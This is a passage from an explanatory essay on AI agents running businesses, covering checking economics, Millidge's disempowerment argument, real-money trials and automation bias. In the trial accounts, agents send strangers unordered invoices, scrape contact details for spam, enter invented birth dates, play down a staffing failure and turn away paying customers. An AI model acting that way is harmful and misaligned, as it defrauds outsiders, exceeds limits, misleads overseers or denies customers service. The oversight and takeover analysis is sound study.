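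False alarms add to people's work. If the first reviewing agent also flags 1% of the correct items, it sends 111 items a day to human reviewers, which is almost three people's work.

Random checks are still useful because they measure the error rate without relying on the agents. In 25 working days, one person can check 1,000 random items that an agent has already reviewed. They should find about two errors if the reviewing agent shares no blind spots with the agents that did the work, and about 11 if it shares some. The person must be able to recognise errors that the agents can't, which becomes less likely if the company has stopped training people.

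A different kind of correlation makes checking easier. If all 80 errors are invoices with the same wrong tax rate, a person who finds one can search for the rest. If 80 such errors occurred every day, random checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one within a five-day week.

A company may not hire a checker even when the checker would prevent more damage than they cost. Suppose an error does $50 of damage and a checker costs $300 a day. Random checks prevent only $40 of damage a day, while targeted checks prevent $480, more than the checker costs. But if customers bear four-fifths of the damage, targeted checks save the company only $96 a day, so it has no reason to hire anyone. The assumption that companies will pay for checking is the weakest step in the theory that scarce checking will keep people employed. Catalini and his co-authors expect firms to gain from unverified work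 while others bear much of the risk. They want liability rules that make firms pay for the damage, so the number of checking jobs would depend heavily on law.

### AI that works alone and AI that only advises

The agents in this example make errors without noticing. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study the simpler case in which workers recognise the problems they can't solve and pass them to someone who knows more. They call the people who answer "solvers". If a worker can solve a fraction z of problems alone, and answering a question takes a fraction h of the time a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support

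1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. With h at 0.5, a solver can support ten workers who each solve 80% of their problems. If AI agents that solve 95% replace them, the same solver can support 40. Cheap and capable agents therefore multiply the value of an expert's time.

The economists compare AI that can work alone with AI that can only advise. When agents work alone at the level of an ordinary worker, they compete with the least knowledgeable people. They also draw the best advisers away to supervise agents, which leaves human workers with weaker ones. The least knowledgeable people lose unless the agents are good enough, while the most knowledgeable gain. When agents are as capable as the advisers, the most knowledgeable people still gain, and the least knowledgeable also gain because they get cheap expert advice. A person whose knowledge exactly matches the AI's loses in either case.

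In this model, AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable workers most, since it answers their questions without competing for their jobs. Experts do better when AI can work alone, and total output is higher because computing power that would otherwise sit idle can do routine work. A rule against AI agents working unsupervised would therefore reduce both inequality and output.

Ide and Talamàs use this distinction to reconcile two sets of findings. In experiments, AI assistants usually help less skilled workers the most. But after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell and those for executives rose. Ide and Talamàs interpret this as a sign that firms were treating AI as a basic co-worker, though the timing alone can't show that AI caused the shift.

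The result for experts holds only while AI knows less than the best people. If AI matches them, the most knowledgeable people lose too. The model also leaves out silent errors, so its solvers spend no time looking for mistakes that nobody has reported. Adding those errors would reduce the number of agents that one expert could supervise.

### Owners who know less than their managers

The owners, who are above the supervisors, have an older problem. They rely on a manager who knows more than they do, which economists call a principal-agent problem. The owner is the principal and the manager is the agent, a use of the word that predates AI agents. Suppose the software company's manager reports that profits fell by $3 million because the market was weak. That may be true, or the manager may have wasted the money on a pet project. The owners can see that profits fell but not why. They can pay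 the manager partly in shares, hire an auditor or find a new manager, but all of these cost money and none is certain to work.

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, described this problem on a national scale in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Shares in many of the largest American companies had spread among so many small holders that none owned enough to direct the managers. Control had therefore separated from ownership and passed to the managers.

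The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that AI would take this separation much further. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), he imagines a peaceful transition in which people start by owning all the capital. Investors who hold shares in many companies already have little reason to study any one of them. AI managers would also think faster, coordinate better with one another and work in new industries that investors don't understand. Millidge thinks people could lose practical control long before they lost their shares.

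He expects their share of wealth to shrink as well. The landowning aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power, but lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. Most of the growth came from factories and railways, and new firms captured much of it. Today's index funds have a similar weakness, because they hold established companies and miss most start-ups. Losses also compound. If the original owners keep 99% of the value in each round of growth, their share falls to 37% after 100 rounds. If they keep half, it falls to 3% after five.

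This second argument requires AI systems to own property. Otherwise, the wealth that the original owners lose goes to other people, as it went from landowners to industrialists. The argument about control doesn't depend on AI ownership, because an AI manager can run a company without owning it. Millidge thinks almost everyone might live far better than today while having little say over the future.

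### Replies to Millidge

Some readers of the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* dispute the history. One says that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replies that this overlooks the families who lost everything to conquest, revolution and land reform.

A third reader says AI systems that faithfully served their owners would eliminate the principal-agent problem. It would be as if aristocrats who owned a given share of capital could also count on the same share of industrialists and workers to devote themselves to enriching them. This would help only if developers built such systems and owners could tell them from systems that only appeared faithful.

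Shareholders today also control firms they don't understand. Few shareholders in a drug company can judge its chemistry, but company law lets them elect directors, who owe duties to the company, and auditors check its accounts. Competitors take customers from a badly run firm. Shareholders who dislike the results can sell, which lowers the share price and can attract a buyer who replaces the management.

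These controls work largely by comparing firms with one another. They would probably expose an automated firm that lost money while its rivals prospered. They would be less useful if AI systems ran nearly every firm and a few similar models also did the auditing. The auditors might miss the same faults as the managers, and shareholders who sold could only buy shares in similar firms. A company with no employees also has no insider who could report fraud. Millidge's argument about control is therefore weak for one automated firm among many ordinary ones, but gets stronger as automated firms become the norm.

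Millidge's remedy is to let AI agents do short, bounded jobs and keep long-term goals in human hands, with help from laws that require human oversight. He believes there is little commercial reason to build agents that pursue long-term goals independently. A LessWrong commenter disagrees, arguing that an employee who can work steadily towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't. Patel's imagined AI chief executive, which plans years ahead, is the kind of system that Millidge would prohibit and that this commenter expects firms to want.

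### Capital allocation as a job

Much of a capital allocator's work is reading accounts, forecasting demand and comparing projects. This is knowledge work, and none of these theories gives a strong reason why it would stay human once AI agents can do other professional work. Patel imagines an automated firm shifting money and computing between its departments according to their results. Outside the firm, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that AI will also take over founding businesses, and that equally good AI advisers will earn every investor the same rate of return. If so, skill would no longer help a poor investor catch up. If one person started with $10,000 and another with $1 million, and both reinvested everything, the second would always have 100 times as much as the first, however fast the economy grew.

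Investing is harder to check than bookkeeping because its results arrive late. A ten-year bet on a new factory can look sound for nine years and then fail. This puts investing in Catalini's Runaway Risk Zone, where an owner can't easily tell a good AI allocator from a lucky one. That might slow the shift to AI allocators but probably wouldn't stop it, since investors have the same difficulty with human fund managers and still give them money.

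Even if an AI system is better at investing than people are, a fund's owners should still decide what its money is for. Whether to avoid weapons makers, or accept a lower return to keep a rural clinic open, depends on what they want. Making these choices may take only a few hours a year, so it is a poor substitute for a job, and people without assets don't get to make them.

Choosing how to allocate capital could become more powerful for the people who have it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will make factories and data centres more important relative to people. The essay adds that such AI would entrench those who already hold power and give society less reason to care about everyone else.

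## Trials in which AI systems ran businesses

Since late 2024, two small companies have tested how far AI agents can run a business by putting them in charge of one. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded to measure what AI agents can do, ran most of the trials. It started with a simulation and moved on to an office fridge, a shop, a café and a batch of online start-ups. The other company, Bottleneck Labs, gave its agents real money and far fewer rules.

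### A simulated vending machine

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI model manages a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500. It looks for suppliers, haggles with them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. A program calculates sales from the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The model must pay a $2 daily fee for the machine, and the run ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or swap the goods, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

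On the September 2026 leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. Claude Opus 5 followed with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. The best score has risen by roughly $822 a month. Andon Labs finds that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at finding cheap stock.

According to the French article *Andon Labs lance Pion*, every model failed the first version of the test when it came out in late 2024, and the best of them emailed the FBI to report a financial cybercrime. Claude Opus 4 overtook the human baseline in May 2025. Models have more room to improve on the newer test. Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's score. This figure is not an average of what people earned.

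The score also excludes the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs plots separately. A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that AI developers charge for.

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran an office shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge and some baskets of goods, with an iPad for checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

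Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When an employee pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days.

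Claudius also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic couldn't establish what had triggered this. It attributed many of the other mistakes to poor tools, and suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to grant discounts.

After that first month, Andon Labs gave Claudius better tools, and newer models replaced the original one. By August 2025 the company had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related firms, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). At that point, according to the report, agents made all the business decisions and people still restocked the machines for a fee. Andon Labs said the best models were running the Anthropic machine at a profit by late 2025. Petersson told Fortune (2026)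 that after six months it did so well that it became "a bit boring", and that he doubted people could do much better.

This is a founder's description of his own product, with no accounts to support it. Because the tools and the models changed together, it is also unclear which made the difference. Not every machine improved, either. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that *Wall Street Journal* reporters tricked a machine set up by Andon Labs into giving away its whole stock, and that it went bankrupt. Slashdot had covered that failure in December 2025, around the time the Anthropic machine was supposedly making money.

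### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Market, which opened in April 2026, put much more money at risk. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. They then gave $100,000 and a company credit card to Luna, an agent that runs on Claude.

Luna, the AI system running a shop in San Francisco, chose the products, set the prices, advertised for staff, interviewed and hired them, and dealt with suppliers. The human clerks opened the shop, stocked the shelves and watched for shoplifters. When an Axios reporter visited for *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), customers had to pick up a phone and tell Luna if they wanted to buy something. An AI system can't legally be an employer, so the clerks must be employed by a company,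 presumably Andon Labs.

Luna bought too much stock, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). It also made mistakes with staff. Backlund told ABC7 New York, in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, that Luna once scheduled nobody for three days and then sent messages playing this down. An AI-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

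Luna was also a lenient manager. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that it approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close, and excused all 27 late arrivals. It also posted one employee's salary in a public channel. In August it dismissed a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna first needed a reminder of the attendance policy it had written.

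Several people had control over the shop even though its organisation chart put Luna, an AI system, on top, and the clerks did much of the checking without officially being its supervisors. One clerk told the *New York Times* that she had to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things. The lead clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that has a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly asked him to remove a loose coaster that was really an electrical cover. Andon Labs's researchers read Luna's messages to staff.

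Soon after the shop opened, Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told KTVU, in *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, that this was unlikely. Later reports of the shop's losses conflict. In August the *New York Times* reported that it had lost $62,000, which would leave $38,000. In September a reporter for the news site SFGATE found that $60,000 remained and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI.

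Five months' rent came to $37,500, which would explain most of the smaller loss. If the goods sell for twice what they cost, the shop has to sell $15,000 a month, or about $500 a day, to cover rent. *IEEE Spectrum*'s reporter found that two customers had come in during the first hour or so of the shift, and neither had bought anything. A human manager might well lose money on that lease too, particularly if sales were not the aim. The lead clerk told Axios in April, "We're not pushing sales", and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs.

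### A café that stopped selling food

Andon Labs opened its Stockholm café the same month, with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. The baristas made the coffee and took instructions over Slack.

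Mona was worse at running the café day to day than at setting it up. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a handful of staff, and on some days it missed the deadline for ordering bread, so the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. An Andon Labs employee blamed the model's limited memory, since it forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could process. The Israeli news site ynet reports in *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* that Mona also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove.

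By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 of goods and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. ynet reports that the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000 over its whole time under Gemini 3.1 Pro. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* gives a loss of only $6,000 under Gemini, perhaps because it leaves out some of those costs.

Andon Labs then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut the orders too much. Over the summer, Mona stopped buying pastries and fresh food altogether because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. By November the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, according to *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), on the Vietnamese site Kenh14. A barista at the café described office workers and families who came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left.

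An AI agent that manages a café by message can easily count wasted pastries, but it gets no record of the customers baristas see leave without buying. This is the reverse of shareholders' problem with managers, because here the staff knew more about the business than the manager did.

Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and that on many of those days Mona's computing cost at least as much as the café's revenue. Replacing a human manager with an AI system saves money only if the system costs less than the manager.

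### Fifteen start-ups in 77 hours

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened Pion, the software behind these businesses, to outsiders on a waiting list. Pion gives agents email, a phone, banking, a browser and a secure place to run programs. Andon Labs says automated monitoring is its top priority for the platform.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* then used Pion for a trial in which three AI models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The models had to think of a product, build a website and find customers. The businesses went live on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules: no unsolicited messages to strangers, easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and no products that a customer could get by asking a chatbot. Faisal also writes that the rules allowed no human help, but the agents could evidently pass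 some chores to a person, since GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests to do so.

All 15 businesses lost money. The spending column below adds each model's revenue to its losses.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything because the benchmark ranks models by average profit. An agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have lost nothing and beaten all three. Astra came closest to doing that. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and applied the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor it could have served in time. Andon Labs describes Astra as "calculating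 that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs said the calculation was based more on pessimism than on data.

Fable's best sellers were printed programmes for funeral services and energy reports that builders need for permits. All its customers came through Google advertisements, and 1.7% of the people who clicked bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost as much as Fable spent, so most of its loss came from turning too few visitors into buyers. But a person who had opened the same shops only three days earlier would probably have fallen short of 4% as well, and would have had to pay for the goods in any extra orders.

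The ranking could easily change in a second run. The funeral shop lost $503, half of Fable's total loss, and without it Fable's average loss would have been $128. The run also took place in the weeks before Christmas. Andon Labs left out the cost of computing, which might have been larger than any of these losses.

The three models also differed in how they treated rules. Neon was the most independent, completing tasks that the others passed to a person, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable declined to enter a false birth date. An owner who looked only at profit would have missed this difference, which a human controller would need to know about before letting an agent work alone.

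### Invoices for work that nobody ordered

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs gave GPT 5.6 Sol $350, a computer, 24 hours and a working iPhone app with 61 users. It told the model to grow the business as much as possible and set almost no rules. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports no new revenue and a total loss of $447. The agent's accounts fell by only $99.50, so the rest was presumably the cost of running the model.

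The agent spent that $99.50 on 50 paid testers and encouraged them to buy the app, in effect paying people to become customers. It repeatedly emailed the app's existing testers and changed the price six times in the final 12 hours, finally making the app free. The app finished with 66 users.

Some of its trouble had nothing to do with business judgement. Checks that keep bots off websites stopped it from posting on Reddit and other sites where people promote apps, a bank's card service was faulty, and the computer ran out of memory and froze for three hours. A human founder would have passed the bot checks easily, but an AI-run firm would face them too, so they count against full automation.

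The second run, in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave seven models $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that checks computer code and, when its email provider blocked it, sent strangers 50 invoices worth $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. In its log, it described this as "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum, sent them advertisements for a résumé service and billed people $81. Other models did very little, and one paused for more than 40 hours.

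Bottleneck Labs stopped Qwen's run and cancelled the invoices after the strangers who received them discovered the problem and complained. Without those complaints, the agent could have gone on billing. The instruction set a goal and a deadline but no limits, so the result shows what these models did under pressure without close supervision. It doesn't show how they would behave in a firm that had banned unsolicited email, as Andon Labs did.

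Running the seven models cost about $2,800, or $400 each, which is more than the money each agent started with.

### Why simulated profits and real losses fit together

The simulated vending machine already has customers, and the model has to buy stock cheaply, price it sensibly and keep the business going for a year. The December start-ups had no customers, and the agents had three days to invent something that strangers would want. A model can be good at running a business with existing demand but bad at finding demand, as many human managers are.

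The simulated machine costs $730 a year, while Andon Market pays $90,000 a year in rent, plus wages. GPT-6 Astra's entire simulated profit would cover two months of that rent.

Real people are also harder to deal with than a program. Simulated suppliers cheat only in ways that the programmers thought of, while the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters could improvise. Dealing with the outside world also often requires a human identity. In Sweden, signing a contract or writing to an authority usually requires an identity app tied to a personal number, which Mona couldn't get, so it had to find workarounds.

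According to ZenML, models may detect that they are in a simulation and act differently, which makes their scores less reliable, but researchers can't rerun a real shop from the same starting point. Andon Labs has begun to build "digital clones", which copy the state of a real business into a simulation so that researchers can test several models from the same moment. These clones would make trials easier to repeat, but they wouldn't show what the customers who walked out of the café had wanted.

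None of these trials resembles the invented software company, which has a few thousand subscribers and a working product. An AI system taking over that company would mostly have to keep existing customers, which is closer to running the vending machine than to launching a start-up. The iPhone app was the nearest real case, but it had only 61 users. The losses and the vending scores are therefore both weak evidence about whether AI could run an established firm. Skyfall AI's plan to buy a company and hand it to an AI system would be a better test, though of only one company.

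### What a fair test against human founders would need

No real-money trial had people do the same task, so a loss is weak evidence about an AI system's ability. Most people with $1,000 and 77 hours would probably lose money too. A fair test would give human founders and AI systems the same budget, tools, rules and deadline, and randomly assign each business idea to one or the other.

Such a test would also have to last at least a year. A three-day test rewards an agent for doing nothing, because advertising and website costs come before most of the sales they might produce. A longer test could set a minimum monthly cost, such as rent, so that an idle business loses money.

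The number of businesses in a trial matters as much as how long it runs. Suppose half of the human-run businesses made a profit after a year and 30% of the AI-run ones did. A trial would need roughly 90 businesses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At Andon Market's budget of $100,000 per business, the trial would cost about $18 million. A trial with five businesses per model can detect only very large differences.

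The accounts should include all costs, including computing, which Andon Labs left out in December. They should count every hour of human help at a market wage, including the time clerks spend correcting the AI manager. They should also put a price on the human founders' hours, since unpaid work can make a small business look profitable. Spam and false invoices should count as costs, even when strangers bear them.

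In trials that compare AI-run businesses with human-run ones, customers should not know which are which. Some people went to Andon Market because they had heard about the experiment, which may have raised its sales, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters set out to ruin their AI-run machine. Human staff could serve the customers in both groups to hide the difference.

Someone without a stake in the results should run these trials and set the measure of success in advance. Andon Labs offers a platform for AI-run companies and gets publicity from amusing failures, and Anthropic develops the model used in several of the trials. Bottleneck Labs published full logs of its seven-model run, so outsiders can at least check what the agents did. In *When AI Agents Run Businesses* (2026), Petersson counts a business as truly AI-run when people would start it to make money rather than as a research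 experiment. The shop and the café do not yet meet this demanding standard.

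## How firms use and supervise AI agents now

AI-run shops and start-ups are still experiments. Evidence on ordinary firms comes mostly from surveys. The main official survey in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Every two weeks, the bureau asks 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that 25.0% of establishments now answer yes, and 28.2% expect to use AI within six months.

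### What "uses AI" means

In that figure, a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 30,000. Weighting by employment gives a higher number because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. Many of those workers may never use AI themselves. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of firms with one to four, according to averages in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

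Firms that count as AI users may use very little AI. The bureau's examples of AI have included voice recognition, so a dental practice that transcribed a few phone calls could truthfully report using it. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% used it only to augment people's tasks. Fewer firms use AI agents. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, a survey of 3,500 businesses, 16% used some form of AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all businesses. Very few of the people interviewed could say what an agent was.

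The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes. After the bureau broadened the question, the figure was about 30% by February 2026. In October the bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence", a name that a presidential order had imposed on federal agencies, with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes slipped from 24.6% to 24.2%. The timing suggests that the new name confused some firms, though nobody has shown that it did.

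Other surveys produce much larger numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 69% said their firms used AI. An October revision with almost 9,000 executives in seven countries raised this to 78%, according to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. In the first version, executives who regularly used AI did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

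Surveys of individuals also find that intensive use is uncommon. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that fewer than 10% of people use generative AI for work daily, based on a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries (Nairametrics, *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge*, 2026). A European Central Bank survey of employed people in the eurozone found that about 18% used AI at work daily in August (Hürriyet Daily News, *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*). The second figure is probably higher partly because it excludes adults without jobs.

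### Start-ups with almost no staff

New firms don't have to reorganise old departments, so they might reach the later stages of automation first. Company registrations are the best-measured sign of this. In the 15 years to 2019, Americans always averaged fewer than 80,000 applications a week to start a business. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they have almost always filed more than 100,000 a week. In Britain, founders registered 28,100 application-software companies in the first half of 2026, 40% more than before. These figures come from The Irish Times (2026), which republished a *Financial Times* report on start-ups that use AI agents.

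The American comparison skips 2020 to 2022, when applications had already jumped during the pandemic, so AI can't explain the whole rise. The British software figure fits an AI explanation better, because agents are best at writing software. Neither series records sales or staff, and an application may lead to a successful company, a hobby or no business.

Most of the evidence on output consists of claims by founders and investors. The founders of a biotech company in Helsinki told the newspaper that an agent was coordinating the construction of a laboratory on a budget of about $500,000, buying instruments and instructing contractors. One investor described a start-up that had no employees and a drug already in animal tests, and said that some companies made "tens of millions" in their first year without venture capital. Toby Mather, co-founder of the start-up Rig, wrote that it had done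 18 months of development in three.

These accounts come from people with something to sell or a fund to promote, and the newspaper heard from few founders whose automated companies had failed. They don't measure revenue per employee, and that figure would also need careful interpretation because a start-up can raise it by using freelancers or paying another company to do the work. An animal test, for instance, usually requires a laboratory whose staff aren't on the start-up's payroll.

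The founders are more informative about the work that remains, since they have less reason to exaggerate it. One founder in London runs a company with a single partner. Each of them has five screens of agents, and the founder says it is exhausting to keep checking the agents' work and finding them new tasks. An investor in the same city says he has never been busier, because he can absorb more information and so has more decisions to make. Vincent Huguet, who co-founded a marketplace for freelancers, expects many such firms to hire eventually. He thinks AI-made products tend to look alike, and that good salespeople will matter more as agents flood customers with spam.

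### How long people leave agents alone

The London founder's agents work through the night. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) suggests that few people give agents that much freedom. Anthropic analysed sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can also let it run without asking.

The study measures turns, the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the moment the agent stops. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while turns below the top 1% mostly stayed about the same length.

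Habits change with experience:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Rate at which users interrupt the agent | 5% | about 9% |

In the table, experienced users seem to trust the agent more and also stop it more often. Both make sense if they have changed how they supervise. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because nothing happens without permission. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The invented software company makes the same change between stages one and two.

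Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. People who dislike the tool tend to leave before their 750th session, so the experienced group is skewed toward people who were comfortable with agents from the start.

Anthropic argues that its models could already do more alone than users allow, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". The growth in long turns supports this because it was smooth and didn't jump with each new model. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds a comparison with an estimate by METR, a group that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

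That comparison is weaker than it looks. METR measures how long a task would take a person, and an agent may finish it much faster, so a 45-minute turn could contain several hours of human work. People also have good reason to keep watching an agent that succeeds only half the time. Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion too, since customers who leave agents running use more computing. The sessions are almost a year old, and AI companies have released far more capable models since then, so agents' abilities and users' habits have probably changed.

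No equally detailed figures cover the agents of OpenAI or Microsoft, though The Decoder notes that both companies also say people ask too little of AI. The nearest comparison is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of teams that build agents for use inside companies. It surveyed practitioners, analysed 86 agents in live or pilot use, and found that 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. In the software company, ten steps might be enough to find a customer's invoice, compare it with the bank records and draft a reply.

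Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams. Many had released their agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and someone is around to notice them. Even agents that deal with outsiders usually help an expert who checks the result, as when an agent prepares a clinician's request for insurance approval. The teams had deliberately limited what their agents could do to keep more control over them, mainly because the agents weren't reliable enough.

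Most of the answers came from people at AI events or in the researchers' own networks, who are likely to be more enthusiastic about agents than the average firm, so it is more striking that they keep agents under such close control. But the researchers collected the data between April and November 2025 and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### How well people check automated work

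Experiments suggest that people miss some errors in the items they read, so the earlier example of checking capacity, which assumed they catch every one, was too generous. In an early experiment, reported in Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications with the help of AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they had concluded that the better system didn't need watching.

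Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion when fixing it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions are common in firms that have just bought AI agents to save time.

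Knowing that an AI system makes mistakes may not be enough to supervise it well. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system they were told was right most of the time but not always. The researchers tested ways to help these people and concluded that meaningful help is hard to provide.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, often for tasks they had no expertise in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid per task also have an incentive to hurry. All four studies that found no bias used specialists on tasks that matched their own work. Some of the studies that found bias did this too, but their evidence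 of bias was much weaker.

This is good news for firms that keep expert checkers, but it doesn't fully rule out the concern raised by Dell'Acqua's result, because his recruiters were professionals. Their task was unusual, though, because they had to guess applicants' mathematical ability from their applications, which recruiters seldom do. The more worrying possibility is that attention depends on how often checkers find errors. Someone who finds an error in every fifth invoice stays alert, but may not if they find only one a month. If so, supervision would get worse as agents improve, even among experts.

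Checking also takes time that firms hoped to save. In the European Central Bank's survey, workers who said AI hadn't increased their output most often blamed the time they spent checking and correcting its results. A manager under pressure can save time by checking less, but the weaker oversight goes unnoticed until an error appears.

If inattention made the software company's checker miss half the errors in the items they read, the targeted checks that caught 9.6 errors a day would catch only 4.8, and the company would think its agents made half as many errors as they did. A firm could measure its checkers' attention by planting known mistakes among the items. Airports already test luggage screeners this way, using machines that occasionally add a fake weapon to an X-ray image. Without such a test, the share of work that a person has approved is weak evidence of how safe the work is.

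### Jobs in firms that adopt AI

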